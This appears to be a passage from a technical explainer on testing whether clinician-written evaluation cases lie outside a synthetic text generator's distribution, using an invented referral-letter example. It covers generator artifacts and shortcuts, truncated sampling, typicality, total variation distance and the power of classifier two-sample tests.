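# Checking that expert-written test cases lie outside a synthetic data generator's distribution

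## Why expert-written cases are compared with the generator's output

Synthetic data is training data produced by a computer program instead of people. Machine-learning developers use it when real examples are scarce, private or expensive to label. Large language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of text, have made it cheap to produce. A developer describes a task, the language model writes thousands of examples with the right answers, and a second model, usually smaller, learns from them.

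*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes thirteen medical projects that deal with texts such as patients' messages, ambulance reports and nurses' handover notes, for which labelled real examples are mostly unavailable. Generating the text can avoid the need to label it afterwards. In several of the projects, the developer specifies the severity of a case in the prompt and the language model writes a message to match, so the label is set before the text is written.

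The second model may learn the first one's writing style and score well for that reason. Human specialists can write separate test cases to check for this. Their cases will expose the problem only if they differ from what the language model produces, so the developer has to measure whether they do.

### The basic terms and an invented example

The *generator* is the process that writes the training cases, which are called *generated cases*. It consists of a language model, its prompts, its sampling settings (which control how randomly the model chooses words) and any filter that removes bad cases. Changing the prompt makes a new generator, even if the language model stays the same. *Expert-written cases* are test cases that human specialists write and that are never used in training.

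Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads referral letters from family doctors and judges whether the patient needs an urgent appointment. The hospital has no real letters it may use, so an engineer runs a generator to produce 10,000 letters, half urgent and half routine, and trains the model on them. Clinicians then write and label 200 test letters. The engineer also runs the generator again to produce 200 more letters, and uses this *fresh generated sample* only for comparison with the clinicians' letters.

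Now suppose that nearly every generated urgent letter mentions the alarming symptom in its first sentence, while the routine letters open with the patient's long-standing conditions. Nothing in medicine requires this pattern, so it is an *artifact*, a regularity that comes from the generator and not from the task. A model that learns "new symptom in the first sentence means urgent" has found a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts the right answer from an artifact or other surface feature, without the intended judgment.

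Anybody could spot this artifact by reading thirty letters. Other artifacts consist of small differences across many features of the text, and one tool for finding them is the *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. An engineer can use embeddings to compute the distance between any two letters. In *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), texts by language models lay closer to one another on average than human texts did, and the distance between the two groups was relatively large. Some of the spread among the human texts surely comes from their many styles and subjects, so the result doesn't prove that two hundred letters by clinicians in one hospital would vary as widely.

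Expert-written cases might still resemble the generator's output. If the engineer gave the clinicians twenty generated letters as a guide to the format, or if a busy clinician had a chatbot draft the text, the alarming symptom may well appear in the first sentence again, as it does in the generated letters. The expert-written test would then amount to a second fresh generated sample, even though it came from experts.

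### Why a generated test set cannot reveal the shortcut

Suppose Model A weighs the symptoms as a clinician would, while Model B applies the first-sentence rule, which gives the right answer for 98 percent of the 10,000 training letters. The rule will also be right for about 98 percent of a fresh generated sample, because the same process produced both sets. Model B therefore gets about 196 of 200 fresh letters right, and Model A can hardly do better. Another 5,000 fresh letters would only measure the 98 percent more precisely. But clinicians mention the alarming detail wherever it comes up, sometimes after a paragraph on blood pressure tablets, so Model B is close to guessing on their letters.

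Testing on generated text is nevertheless common, and almost all of the projects that Apartsin and Aperstein describe do it. In the one most similar to the referral letters, GPT-4 wrote patients' accounts of why they had come to an emergency department, and a small language model, DistilBERT, sorted synthetic test accounts into urgent and non-urgent with 96.4 percent accuracy. In another, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages from women recovering from a caesarean, with the severity set in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini itself got the best score on the test messages, 98 percent, without any training on the task. One would expect this if the messages express severity in a form that GPT-4o-mini easily recognizes. Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that it is still unknown how well any of these models would do with real patients.

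In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) consider a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. Real inputs follow a distribution P, synthetic inputs follow a distribution Q, and the same rule labels both. They show mathematically that if Q covers everything that occurs under P, and no kind of real input is too rare among the synthetic ones, training on enough synthetic data works much as training on real data would. They add that nobody can realistically verify this condition.

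The trouble starts where the generator leaves gaps. Take the extreme case in which real and synthetic inputs never coincide. Write err for a classifier's error rate and h\* for the best possible classifier. If the family of models is flexible enough, then for any small number ε it contains a classifier h with

err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h\*) + ε  and  err_P(h) ≥ 1 − err_P(h\*) − ε.

So h is almost perfect on synthetic inputs, or as close to it as the task allows, and almost as wrong as possible on real ones. It copies the best classifier, h\*, wherever synthetic inputs fall and gives the opposite answer everywhere else. Because h and h\* disagree only where the generator never produces inputs, nothing computed from synthetic data can distinguish them, however much data there is. If the generator misses only part of the real distribution, the same holds for that part.

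Even if the generated cases look very similar to the real ones, the two distributions may share no points. The Wasserstein distance, a common measure of closeness, is the average distance the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. It can be arbitrarily small even when the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, is 1.

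A good score on generated data can still guarantee something about real data if neither the model's output nor the true labelling rule can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. A right answer on a generated case then carries over to every real case within a certain radius of it. Odunlami and colleagues show that the extra error on real data is at most the share of real cases outside all these radii. The radius is hard to determine for a large neural network, but the result explains why closeness to generated cases matters. A good score on generated data guarantees nothing about the real cases outside every radius, so those are the ones worth testing.

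### The classifier with inverted labels

To test whether such a classifier can exist in practice, Odunlami and colleagues built one. They took 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A model that describes pictures in words wrote a caption for each photograph, and four image generators produced synthetic counterparts from the captions. Three generators made the full set and the fourth, which is slow to run, made 1,000, for a total of 32,200 synthetic images. The researchers then trained a classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error rate was up to 0.5 percent on synthetic images and 99.25 percent on real ones, so anyone choosing between models by their synthetic scores would have rated it highly.

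The experiment also suggests that the real and synthetic images hardly overlap, even though many of the synthetic ones are photorealistic. One model came very close to fitting both the correct and the inverted labels. If the generators had covered the real distribution, the same kinds of picture would have carried both correct and inverted labels, and with enough data no model could have fit both.

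The classifier behind the 99.25 percent was produced using real images with deliberately wrong labels, and Odunlami and colleagues think one like it would almost certainly never arise in normal training, so the figure is not a forecast. They also trained 90 networks of 14 types normally, on synthetic images alone, and compared each network's error on synthetic images with its error on real ones. Networks with lower synthetic error tended to have lower real error. For the generator with the strongest correlation of the four, a linear fit to the synthetic errors explained 92 percent of the variation in the real errors (r² = 0.92). A developer who picks the model with the lowest synthetic error will therefore probably pick one of the better models. But the correlation doesn't show how large that model's real error is, because every network could still do much worse on real images than on synthetic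 ones.

The result also depends partly on luck. In a toy version of the problem, the researchers gradually moved a disk of synthetic points away from the real points and across the line that divides the two classes. At one intermediate position, where no labels had been inverted, the best training runs still reached the lowest possible error on real points, while the worst did no better than chance.

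### What ordinary training on generated cases leaves behind

Text classifiers seem to pick up traits of the generator that wrote their training text. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an outsider can tell that a classifier learned from synthetic text just by querying it. (The "artifact" in their title means a product such as a trained classifier, not what the word means above.) The classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive, sorted news by topic, or detected spam. Some learned only from real text, others from synthetic text or a mixture. Four language models from 2023 wrote the synthetic texts.

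The auditor sends a classifier 200 synthetic texts and averages the confidence it assigns to the right label. A high average means that the classifier probably learned from synthetic text. The auditor sets the threshold using 20 reference classifiers whose training data are known. This gave the correct verdict 86.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Counting right answers worked less well (76.5 percent against 87.0 in a preliminary comparison), because classifiers tend to label synthetic texts correctly whether or not they learned from synthetic text. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because a language model told to write "a positive review" produces features typical of positive reviews, which makes the classes easier to separate than in real text. If so, the hospital's generator would tend to do the same when told to write "an urgent letter".

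This is good evidence that classifiers learn patterns peculiar to generated text, but weaker evidence that learning them hurts the classifiers. Wu and colleagues had made sure that the classifiers trained on synthetic text performed about as well as the others on real test texts. For two of the three tasks, the language models had paraphrased real articles and emails, which presumably kept the synthetic texts closer to real ones than letters written from scratch would be.

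There is also evidence against the worry. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected synthetic data to strengthen a crude strategy that a language model already used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested this with HANS, a test set that targets known strategies of this kind, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. Further training of Llama-2-7B on synthetic examples did not increase its reliance on the strategy, but did not reliably reduce it either. This result covers only one model and one known strategy. It may not apply to an artifact that a generator newly introduces, like the first-sentence pattern, since HANS could settle the question only because its designers knew which strategy to look for.

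Generated test cases may also be easy, even if the trained model has learned no shortcut. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) examines injury recognition in photographs for a robotic triage system. The researchers had 362 images of 211 subjects, who were actors and medical manikins with make-up wounds. For each of five generation methods, they hand-picked about 50 good synthetic images and used them to test classifiers trained on real photographs and altered copies of those photographs. Recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds, was 11 to 45 percent higher on the synthetic images than on matched real ones, depending on the method. The researchers conclude that generated images tend to be simplified, typical instances of their class, without the dirt, bad light and awkward angles found in real photographs.

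Part of that gap may come from how they chose the images. They selected for visual coherence and agreement with the label, which tends to favor clear pictures. But a similar gap appears in text. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), benchmarks written by language models were easier for models to solve than the human-written versions, even though human raters often judged the generated items to be more valid. For the hospital, a score of 98 percent on the fresh generated sample may therefore overstate even Model A's ability, and a drop on the clinicians' letters could mean that the model uses a shortcut or only that the letters are harder.

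### Four families of checks

Before the hospital can interpret any such drop, it needs to know whether and how the clinicians' 200 letters differ from the 200 fresh generated ones. Four kinds of checks compare the letters, though none of them measures what the model has learned. In a classifier two-sample test, the engineer trains a separate classifier to tell the two sets apart and tests whether it beats chance on letters it wasn't trained on. Checks in embedding space measure how far the clinicians' letters lie from the generated ones and how many of them have a generated letter close by. Overlap checks count the phrases, sentence patterns and ways of ordering a case that the two sets share. In a self-recognition check, the engineer shows letters to the generator's own language model and asks it which ones it wrote.

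## What it means for a case to lie outside a generator's distribution

These checks all bear on whether the clinicians' letters lie outside the generator's distribution, Q, which gives every possible letter the probability that one run of the generator produces it. The clinicians' letters have their own distribution, P. "Outside" can mean four different things, and a letter may be outside in one sense and well inside in another. It can mean that the generator could not have produced the letter, so the letter's probability under Q is exactly zero. It can mean that the generator could have produced the letter, but that the letter is atypical of what the generator writes. Applied to all 200 letters together, it can mean that P and Q differ. Or it can mean that the letter is of a kind the generator doesn't write, such as an urgent letter that mentions the alarming symptom late.

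### Letters with zero probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands. At each position it computes a score z for every token v in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

q(v | prompt and text so far) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

An exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole letter is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the special token that ends it, so it is also positive. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) points out that any finite text therefore has a positive probability under any prompt. This includes every letter the clinicians could write, the same letters in Welsh, and pages of random characters. The probabilities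 are minute. For example, a 300-token letter whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁰. But no letter is impossible if the generator samples from these probabilities unchanged and has no filter.

Developers usually don't sample from a model's full distribution, because the small probabilities of unlikely tokens add up. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, supposes that implausible tokens together have 3 percent of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens will then almost certainly contain at least one, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote incoherent text when they sampled from its full distribution. They proposed nucleus (top-p) sampling, which keeps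 the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the rest to zero and rescales those it kept. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps the k most probable tokens. The temperature setting divides all the scores by a constant, which makes unlikely tokens rarer or more frequent but never removes them.

Suppose a letter so far reads "She has had chest pain for three", and the model gives "days" a probability of 0.50, "weeks" 0.30, "months" 0.12, "hours" 0.05 and everything else 0.03. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the generator keeps "days", "weeks" and "months", which total 0.92. It cannot write "hours" at this point, though a clinician easily might, so a word with zero probability under the generator can still be plausible. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives a real example. After "My name", GPT-2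 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 rules out every other continuation, even "was".

An engineer who has the model's probabilities can check whether the generator could have produced a given letter. She gives the model the generator's prompt and checks, token by token, whether each token in the clinician's letter is in the set that the generator would have kept at that position. A single token outside the set gives the whole letter zero probability, though a strict check would also try the other ways of splitting the same text into tokens. If the generator uses many prompts, the letter is impossible only if it fails under every one of them. Filters can also make a letter impossible, for example by discarding any letter of more than 400 words, whatever its tokens.

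In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran the token check on human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles with five open models. On average, the models could not have sampled 18.1 percent of the human writers' tokens with k = 10, 8.1 percent with k = 50, 8.0 percent with p = 0.9 and 0.8 percent with p = 0.99. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models with k = 10, the rate was 42.4 percent for pieces of content words and 12.0 percent for pieces of function words such as "the" and "of".

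If tokens passed or failed independently, about one in 17 million human texts of 200 tokens would pass at p = 0.9, and about one in five at p = 0.99. The tokens aren't independent, and Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against inferring rates for whole passages from rates for tokens. Referral letters may also be more predictable than novels. Even so, at p = 0.9 the hospital should expect nearly all of the clinicians' letters to be impossible for the generator to produce, simply because people wrote them. The engineer can prove that a letter is impossible from a single token, but impossibility is so easy to achieve that it is weak evidence that the letter tests anything new.

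### Letters the generator could write but hardly ever would

A very low probability isn't enough to show that a letter lies outside the generator's distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13 percent. The number of heads will be between 85 and 95 about 94 percent of the time. If someone reported 100 heads, we would therefore suspect a different coin, even though that is the most probable sequence.

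Information theory makes this exact. The surprise of an outcome x, in bits, is −log₂ Q(x), and the average surprise is the distribution's entropy. A sequence is *typical* if its surprise per toss is within a small tolerance of the entropy per toss. For this coin the entropy is 0.47 bits, and 100 heads have a surprise of only 0.15 bits per toss, so the run of heads is atypical because it is too predictable. With a tolerance of 0.16 bits, the typical sequences are those with 85 to 95 heads. For letters, the engineer can compare a letter's surprise per token with the average over the fresh generated sample. She has to compute both with the model's full probabilities, because under truncated sampling a single excluded token would make the surprise infinite. A letter may be atypical because it is full of unexpected words or because it contains only stock phrases.

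*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) used the idea to explain an odd result with images. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs, yet it never produced anything resembling a house number. The researchers conjectured that, for this model, house numbers are like the run of heads. Choi, Jang and Alemi had reported the same kind of result in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) and considered the same explanation, but decided that it was not crucial.

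Nalisnick and colleagues built a test that measures how far the average surprise of a batch of images is from the training data's average, in either direction. They drew many batches of the same size from held-out images similar to the training data, and set the tolerance at the deviation that 99 percent of those batches stayed below. With a model trained on animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1 percent of batches of familiar images.

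The test also failed badly in some cases. Another type of model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave pictures of typed characters almost the same spread of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1 percent of batches even when they held 25 characters. For a model trained on faces, photographs of animals and vehicles were even closer to the expected surprise than held-out faces were. So a large deviation is good evidence that a batch came from outside the model's distribution, but a small deviation is only weak evidence that it came from inside.

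If the coin lands heads ninety times and then tails ten times, the sequence has exactly the surprise of a typical one, because the definition ignores the order of the tosses. Likewise, a letter may have an ordinary surprise per token and still describe something that the generator never writes about. Typicality is less promising for single inputs than for batches, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) noted that nobody had yet made it work for single inputs in general. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a flawless model of the data would not be enough without extra assumptions. Part of the argument is that probability densities change when the same data are expressed in different coordinates. That part does not apply to text, because a letter has a probability rather than a density,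 but the problem in the coin example still does.

### Differences between whole sets

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. An event here is any collection of letters, such as all letters about chest pain. Half the sum of the differences over single letters gives the same number:

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

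Suppose for simplicity that there are only three kinds of referral letter, and that within each kind the clinicians and the generator write alike.

| Kind of letter | Generator | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Breathlessness | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Unexplained weight loss | 0% | 30% | 30 points |

The differences add up to 60 percentage points, and half of that is 30, so the distance is 0.3. Matching the clinicians' mix would require replacing 30 percent of the generator's letters. The distance also determines how accurately the best possible classifier could tell the two sources apart.

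The two sets clearly differ, but 70 percent of the clinicians' letters are about chest pain or breathlessness and could just as well have come from the generator. The sets can differ even when no letter is unusual. If the generator wrote 70 percent of its letters about chest pain and 30 percent about breathlessness, and the clinicians did the reverse, the distance would be 0.4, larger than before. The distance can also be small when some letters are unusual. If 2 of the 200 letters described a condition that the generator never mentions and the rest matched its output, the distance would be about 0.01, yet those 2 would be the most informative letters in the test.

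The distance also depends on how finely the letters are sorted. The table sorts them by complaint. If they were sorted by exact wording, the distance would be close to 1 for any generator that samples with p = 0.9, because nearly everything the clinicians write has zero probability under such a generator. Merging letters into broader kinds never increases the distance. A figure like 0.3 therefore means little unless the engineer also reports how she sorted the letters. Counting identical letters in the two samples would not solve this problem, because two batches of 200 letters from the same generator would probably have none in common and so would look completely different.

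*Human Texts Are Outliers* raises a further difficulty with P, arguing that human writing doesn't form one coherent distribution because authors, subjects and genres vary too much for any limited sample to represent. The hospital can avoid this problem by defining P narrowly, as the distribution of letters that these clinicians write under these instructions. Any distance between P and Q then applies to these clinicians, not to family doctors in general.

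### Kinds of letter that the generator doesn't write

The remaining meaning requires a rule k that assigns each letter to a kind, for example by diagnosis, by the patient's age group, or by where the alarming symptom appears. A letter x is outside if the generator's total probability for its kind, Q(k(x)), is zero or below a small threshold that the engineer fixes beforehand. This meaning matters most for shortcuts. The first-sentence rule fails on urgent letters that mention the symptom late, and those letters form a kind even if their wording is ordinary.

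Odunlami and colleagues likewise separate the part of the real distribution that the generator covers from the part it misses. In the table, the uncovered part is the 30 percent of letters about weight loss. A model that is always right about chest pain and breathlessness and always wrong about weight loss would score 100 percent on generated letters and 70 percent on the clinicians' letters. But they divide individual inputs, not kinds, and with truncated sampling that would put almost all human text in the uncovered part. Sorting by kind gives a more useful answer, but it requires someone to judge which kinds matter. For referral letters, clinicians are better placed to do this than the engineer.

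### Four hard cases

Suppose a clinician's letter matches a generated one word for word, except that it has curly quotation marks where the generator always uses straight ones. Truncated sampling may well exclude the curly mark, which would make it impossible for the generator to produce the letter. If all the clinicians' letters have curly marks and no generated letter does, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, its maximum. Yet any medical classification would put the letter in a familiar category. The letter is also close to typical, because a token with a probability of one in a million adds 20 bits of surprise, which raises the average in a 300-token letter from, say, 2 bits per token to about 2.07. The quotation marks are an irrelevant difference, meaning one that has no bearing on the judgment the hospital wants to test.

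Suppose a clinician rewrites a generated letter in her own words, keeping the same findings in the same order. At p = 0.9, the new letter is almost certainly impossible for the generator to produce, and if her phrasing is unusual, it may also be atypical. But the alarming symptom is still in the first sentence, so the first-sentence rule still gives the right answer, and the rewritten letter is no better than the original as a test for the shortcut.

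A rare condition can be missing from a generator's sample even if the generator sometimes writes about it. Suppose a clinician describes a patient with a tumor of the adrenal gland, and none of the 10,000 generated letters mentions one. If the generator writes such letters at a rate r, and each letter is an independent draw, the chance of seeing none in n letters is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 letters, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.03 percent, but not that it is zero. At a rate just under that limit, nearly 300 in a million letters would mention an adrenal tumor. The fresh generated sample is much weaker evidence, since finding none in 200 letters only puts the rate below about 1.5 percent. A token check could show that one particular letter about the tumor is impossible,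 but there are too many ways of describing the condition to check them all. Whether the true rate is 0.01 percent or zero hardly matters for the trained model, because its training data contained no example either way.

The engineer may find that the generator never mentions the alarming symptom late, add "mention the most worrying symptom in passing" to the prompt, and get such letters from the same language model. The clinicians' letters of this kind, which were outside the old generator's distribution, are inside the new one's. All the probabilities in this section are conditional on the prompt and the sampling settings. In one comparison by Garcés Arias and colleagues, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excluded 8.8 percent of human-chosen tokens. A rule that keeps every token above a fixed minimum probability excluded 4.2 percent with the same models.

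A claim that a letter lies outside the generator's distribution needs to name the model version, prompts, sampling settings and filters. If any of these change, the engineer needs to generate a new sample. Lying outside the distribution also doesn't prove that an expert wrote the letter. A clinician who asks a chatbot for a draft, using a prompt very different from the hospital's, may get a letter that the generator would never produce, even if the chatbot runs on the same model.

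### Which checks bear on which meaning

A classifier two-sample test compares P and Q as wholes. If the classifier beats chance, the sets differ, but perhaps only in their quotation marks. Checks in embedding space can test each letter separately. They measure whether a clinician's letter has a generated one nearby, which roughly indicates whether the generator writes letters of that kind, though the kinds are then whatever the embedding groups together. Overlap checks group letters by wording and structure, and they are the most likely to show that the rewritten letter still puts its symptom first. Self-recognition probably comes closest to measuring typicality, because a model guessing whether it wrote a text can use how predictable the text is under that model. However, it tests the language model more than the generator, because the model may also recognize letters it would write under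 another prompt. None of these checks can prove that a letter has zero probability, which requires the token check or knowledge of the filters.

A difference between the two sets also doesn't show which letters cause it. Suppose that 60 of the clinicians' 200 letters mention the alarming symptom late and the other 140 follow the generator's pattern. A classifier could well tell the two sets apart, and the hospital might conclude that all 200 letters are a fair test. Model B, which relies on the first-sentence rule, would get about 137 of the 140 right and about half of the 60, or roughly 84 percent overall. The engineer could mistake it for a decent model that makes some more errors on harder letters. It would score only about 50 percent on the 60 letters alone, but the engineer can't calculate that without knowing which 60 they are.

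## Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

A classifier two-sample test can reveal a difference between the clinicians' letters and the generated ones even if the engineer doesn't know what to look for. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman and work out a simple version. The classifier predicts only whether a letter came from a clinician or the generator, not how urgent it is.

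### The test in five steps

The hospital has 400 letters for the test, 200 by clinicians and 200 from the fresh generated sample. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Label every clinician's letter 1 and every generated letter 0.
2. Shuffle the letters and split them into a training half and a test half, with 100 letters of each kind in both.
3. Train a classifier on the training half. For any letter z, it outputs f(z), its estimate of the probability that a clinician wrote z.
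4. Run it on the test half, count an answer as "clinician" when f(z) is above 1/2, and compute the share of right answers.
5. Calculate how often an accuracy at least this high would occur if the two distributions were the same. This is the p-value. If it is below a limit α, fixed beforehand and usually 5 percent, reject the hypothesis that they are the same.

The last step is easy because a letter would contain no information about its label if the distributions were the same. Any classifier would then be right half the time on average, and the number of right answers would behave like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, where n is the number of test letters. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal:

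accuracy ~ N(1/2, 1/(4n))

If the classifier is only guessing, the standard error of its accuracy is the square root of 1/(4n), which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 test letters. A classifier that gets 124 of the 200 right, or 62 percent, is 3.4 standard errors above chance, and guessing would do at least that well only about 4 times in 10,000. The calculation is valid even for a bad classifier, which is more likely to miss a real difference but doesn't raise the rate of false alarms.

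Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on 5,903 papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, using a small neural network with 20 hidden units as the classifier. They compared papers on Bayesian inference with papers on deep learning, with 216 papers in the test part and α set at 1 percent. The test detected the difference in all 500 repetitions. When both samples were papers on Bayesian inference, it raised a false alarm in 0.2 percent of repetitions. Papers on two different subjects are easy to tell apart, so the test may need many more examples for letters that describe the same kinds of patients in the same format.

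### How many letters the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of new letters, is 1/2 + ε. Theorem 1 of Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives the approximate power, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

For a true accuracy of 55 percent, ε is 0.05. With 200 test letters and α at 5 percent, the numerator is 0.707 − 0.822 = −0.115 and the denominator is 0.497. Their ratio is −0.23, and Φ(−0.23) is about 0.41. The test would therefore miss this difference more often than it found it. The same formula gives the power for other cases:

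| Test letters | True accuracy 51% | True accuracy 55% | True accuracy 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 17% | 52% |
| 200 | 9% | 41% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 94% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 64% | over 99% | over 99% |

To detect a true accuracy of 55 percent four times out of five, the engineer would need about 620 test letters. Clinicians would have to write 310 of them, and more for the training half.

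If the engineer trains the classifier on more letters, its true accuracy should rise, but fewer letters remain to measure it with. A flexible classifier can find more complicated patterns than a simple one, but it needs more training letters. Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022), in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, consider the test unsuitable for small data sets because some of the data must be set aside for training. They add that it loses power because accuracy can take only certain values. With 200 test letters, a classifier that guesses at random gets 112 or more right 5.2 percent of the time and 113 or more right 3.9 percent of the time. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 5 percent, the test has to require 113, which makes it slightly stricter than the engineer intended.

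### From accuracy to total variation distance

The accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the clinicians' distribution, P, and the generator's, Q. Any classifier divides all possible letters into a set A, which it attributes to clinicians, and the rest, which it attributes to the generator. It is right about a clinician's letter with probability P(A) and about a generated letter with probability 1 − Q(A). If half the letters come from each source,

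accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

The total variation distance is the largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A). The best possible classifier reaches it by choosing as A all the letters that are more probable under P than under Q, and so

best accuracy = (1 + TV(P, Q)) / 2

In the earlier example with three kinds of letter, where the distance was 0.3, the best classifier labels letters about weight loss as written by clinicians and all others as generated. It correctly labels 30 percent of the clinicians' letters and all the generated ones, for an average of 65 percent, or (1 + 0.3)/2.

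No classifier can beat the best one, so every classifier's true accuracy satisfies

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

With 62 percent, the estimated bound is 0.24. But 62 percent comes from only 200 letters, and the true accuracy may be lower. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, subtract a margin for this. Write a₁ for the accuracy on the clinicians' test letters, a₀ for the accuracy on the generated ones, and n₁ and n₀ for their numbers. The lower end of a one-sided 95 percent interval is then

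a₁ + a₀ − 1 − 1.645 × √( a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₀(1 − a₀)/n₀ )

If both accuracies are 62 percent on 100 letters each, the bound is 0.24 − 0.11, or about 0.13. The engineer can be fairly confident that the distance is at least 0.13. It may be far larger, because the bound reflects only the differences this classifier has learned to use.

Classifiers have reached much higher accuracies on shorter texts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit users. They trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, to separate these from an equal number of human replies. It was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model and platform, which implies a distance of at least about 0.7. Accuracy was still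 70 to 80 percent after the researchers adjusted the models and prompts to make the replies more human-like. Given such accuracy on single sentences, the 62 percent on whole letters may mainly reflect how little a classifier can learn from 200 training letters. The engineer can check this by training on 50, 100, 150 and 200 letters in turn. If accuracy is still rising at 200, a larger sample would probably give a distance well above 0.24.

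### When rejecting "same distribution" counts as a pass

People who build generators use this test with the opposite aim. They hope the classifier fails, because they want synthetic data that nobody can tell from real data. For synthetic computer logs, *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) treats an AUC near 0.5 as a sign of high realism. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random real item as more likely to be real than a random synthetic one. For tables of data, *TabSCM* (2026) reports 1 − (2 × AUC − 1) under the name of the classifier two-sample test, so 1 means indistinguishable and 0 means perfectly separated. A reader could easily mistake a score of 0.95 on this scale for strong evidence of a difference, when it means that the classifier found almost none.

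The hospital hopes that the classifier can tell the two sets apart, so rejecting the hypothesis that they have the same distribution counts as a pass. A large enough sample makes this easy. On 10,000 test items, an accuracy of 51 percent is statistically significant, at two standard errors above chance. But it implies a distance between the distributions of at least 0.02, and only 0.004 at the lower end of the confidence interval. Michel and Näf remark that the hypothesis of identical distributions is "seldom strictly true", and cite Friedman's point that with enough data a sufficiently flexible classifier will reject it however small the difference is. If the hospital's generator uses top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the hospital hardly needs a test to reject the hypothesis, because that setting already excludes nearly everything the clinicians write.

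With a small expert set, the test can instead miss a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55 percent, a test on 200 letters has a 59 percent chance of missing the difference, and the hospital might then throw away a useful set. A score of 104 out of 200 is consistent with a true accuracy of up to about 58 percent, and another classifier might do much better, so low accuracy doesn't show that the two distributions are the same.

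A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the sample, and the hospital needs to know them separately. It should report the accuracy on each source, the number of test letters, the estimated bound and its lower end. If it wants a pass mark, it could set one before running the test, such as a lower end above 0.1, though any such figure is a judgment. A pass mark can rule out trivially small differences, but even perfect separation may come from an irrelevant difference. For example, Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that their classifiers could recognize generated photographs by faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels.

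The engineer can also compare the result with differences she already understands. In *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, Park, Choi and Jeon (2025) made a similar comparison with hotel reviews. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase human reviews and then paraphrase its own paraphrases. They reasoned that if GPT-3.5 wrote like the reviewers, the gap between the reviews and the first paraphrases should resemble the gap between the first and second paraphrases. They compared how the texts clustered in embedding space and concluded that the generated text was distinct from the human text. For the referral letters, the engineer could slightly reword the generator's prompt, produce another 200 letters, and train a classifier to separate them from the fresh generated sample. If it reached 70 percent accuracy, then 62 percent for the clinicians' letters would be weak evidence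 that they lie outside the generator's distribution.

### Unequal numbers and letters by the same author

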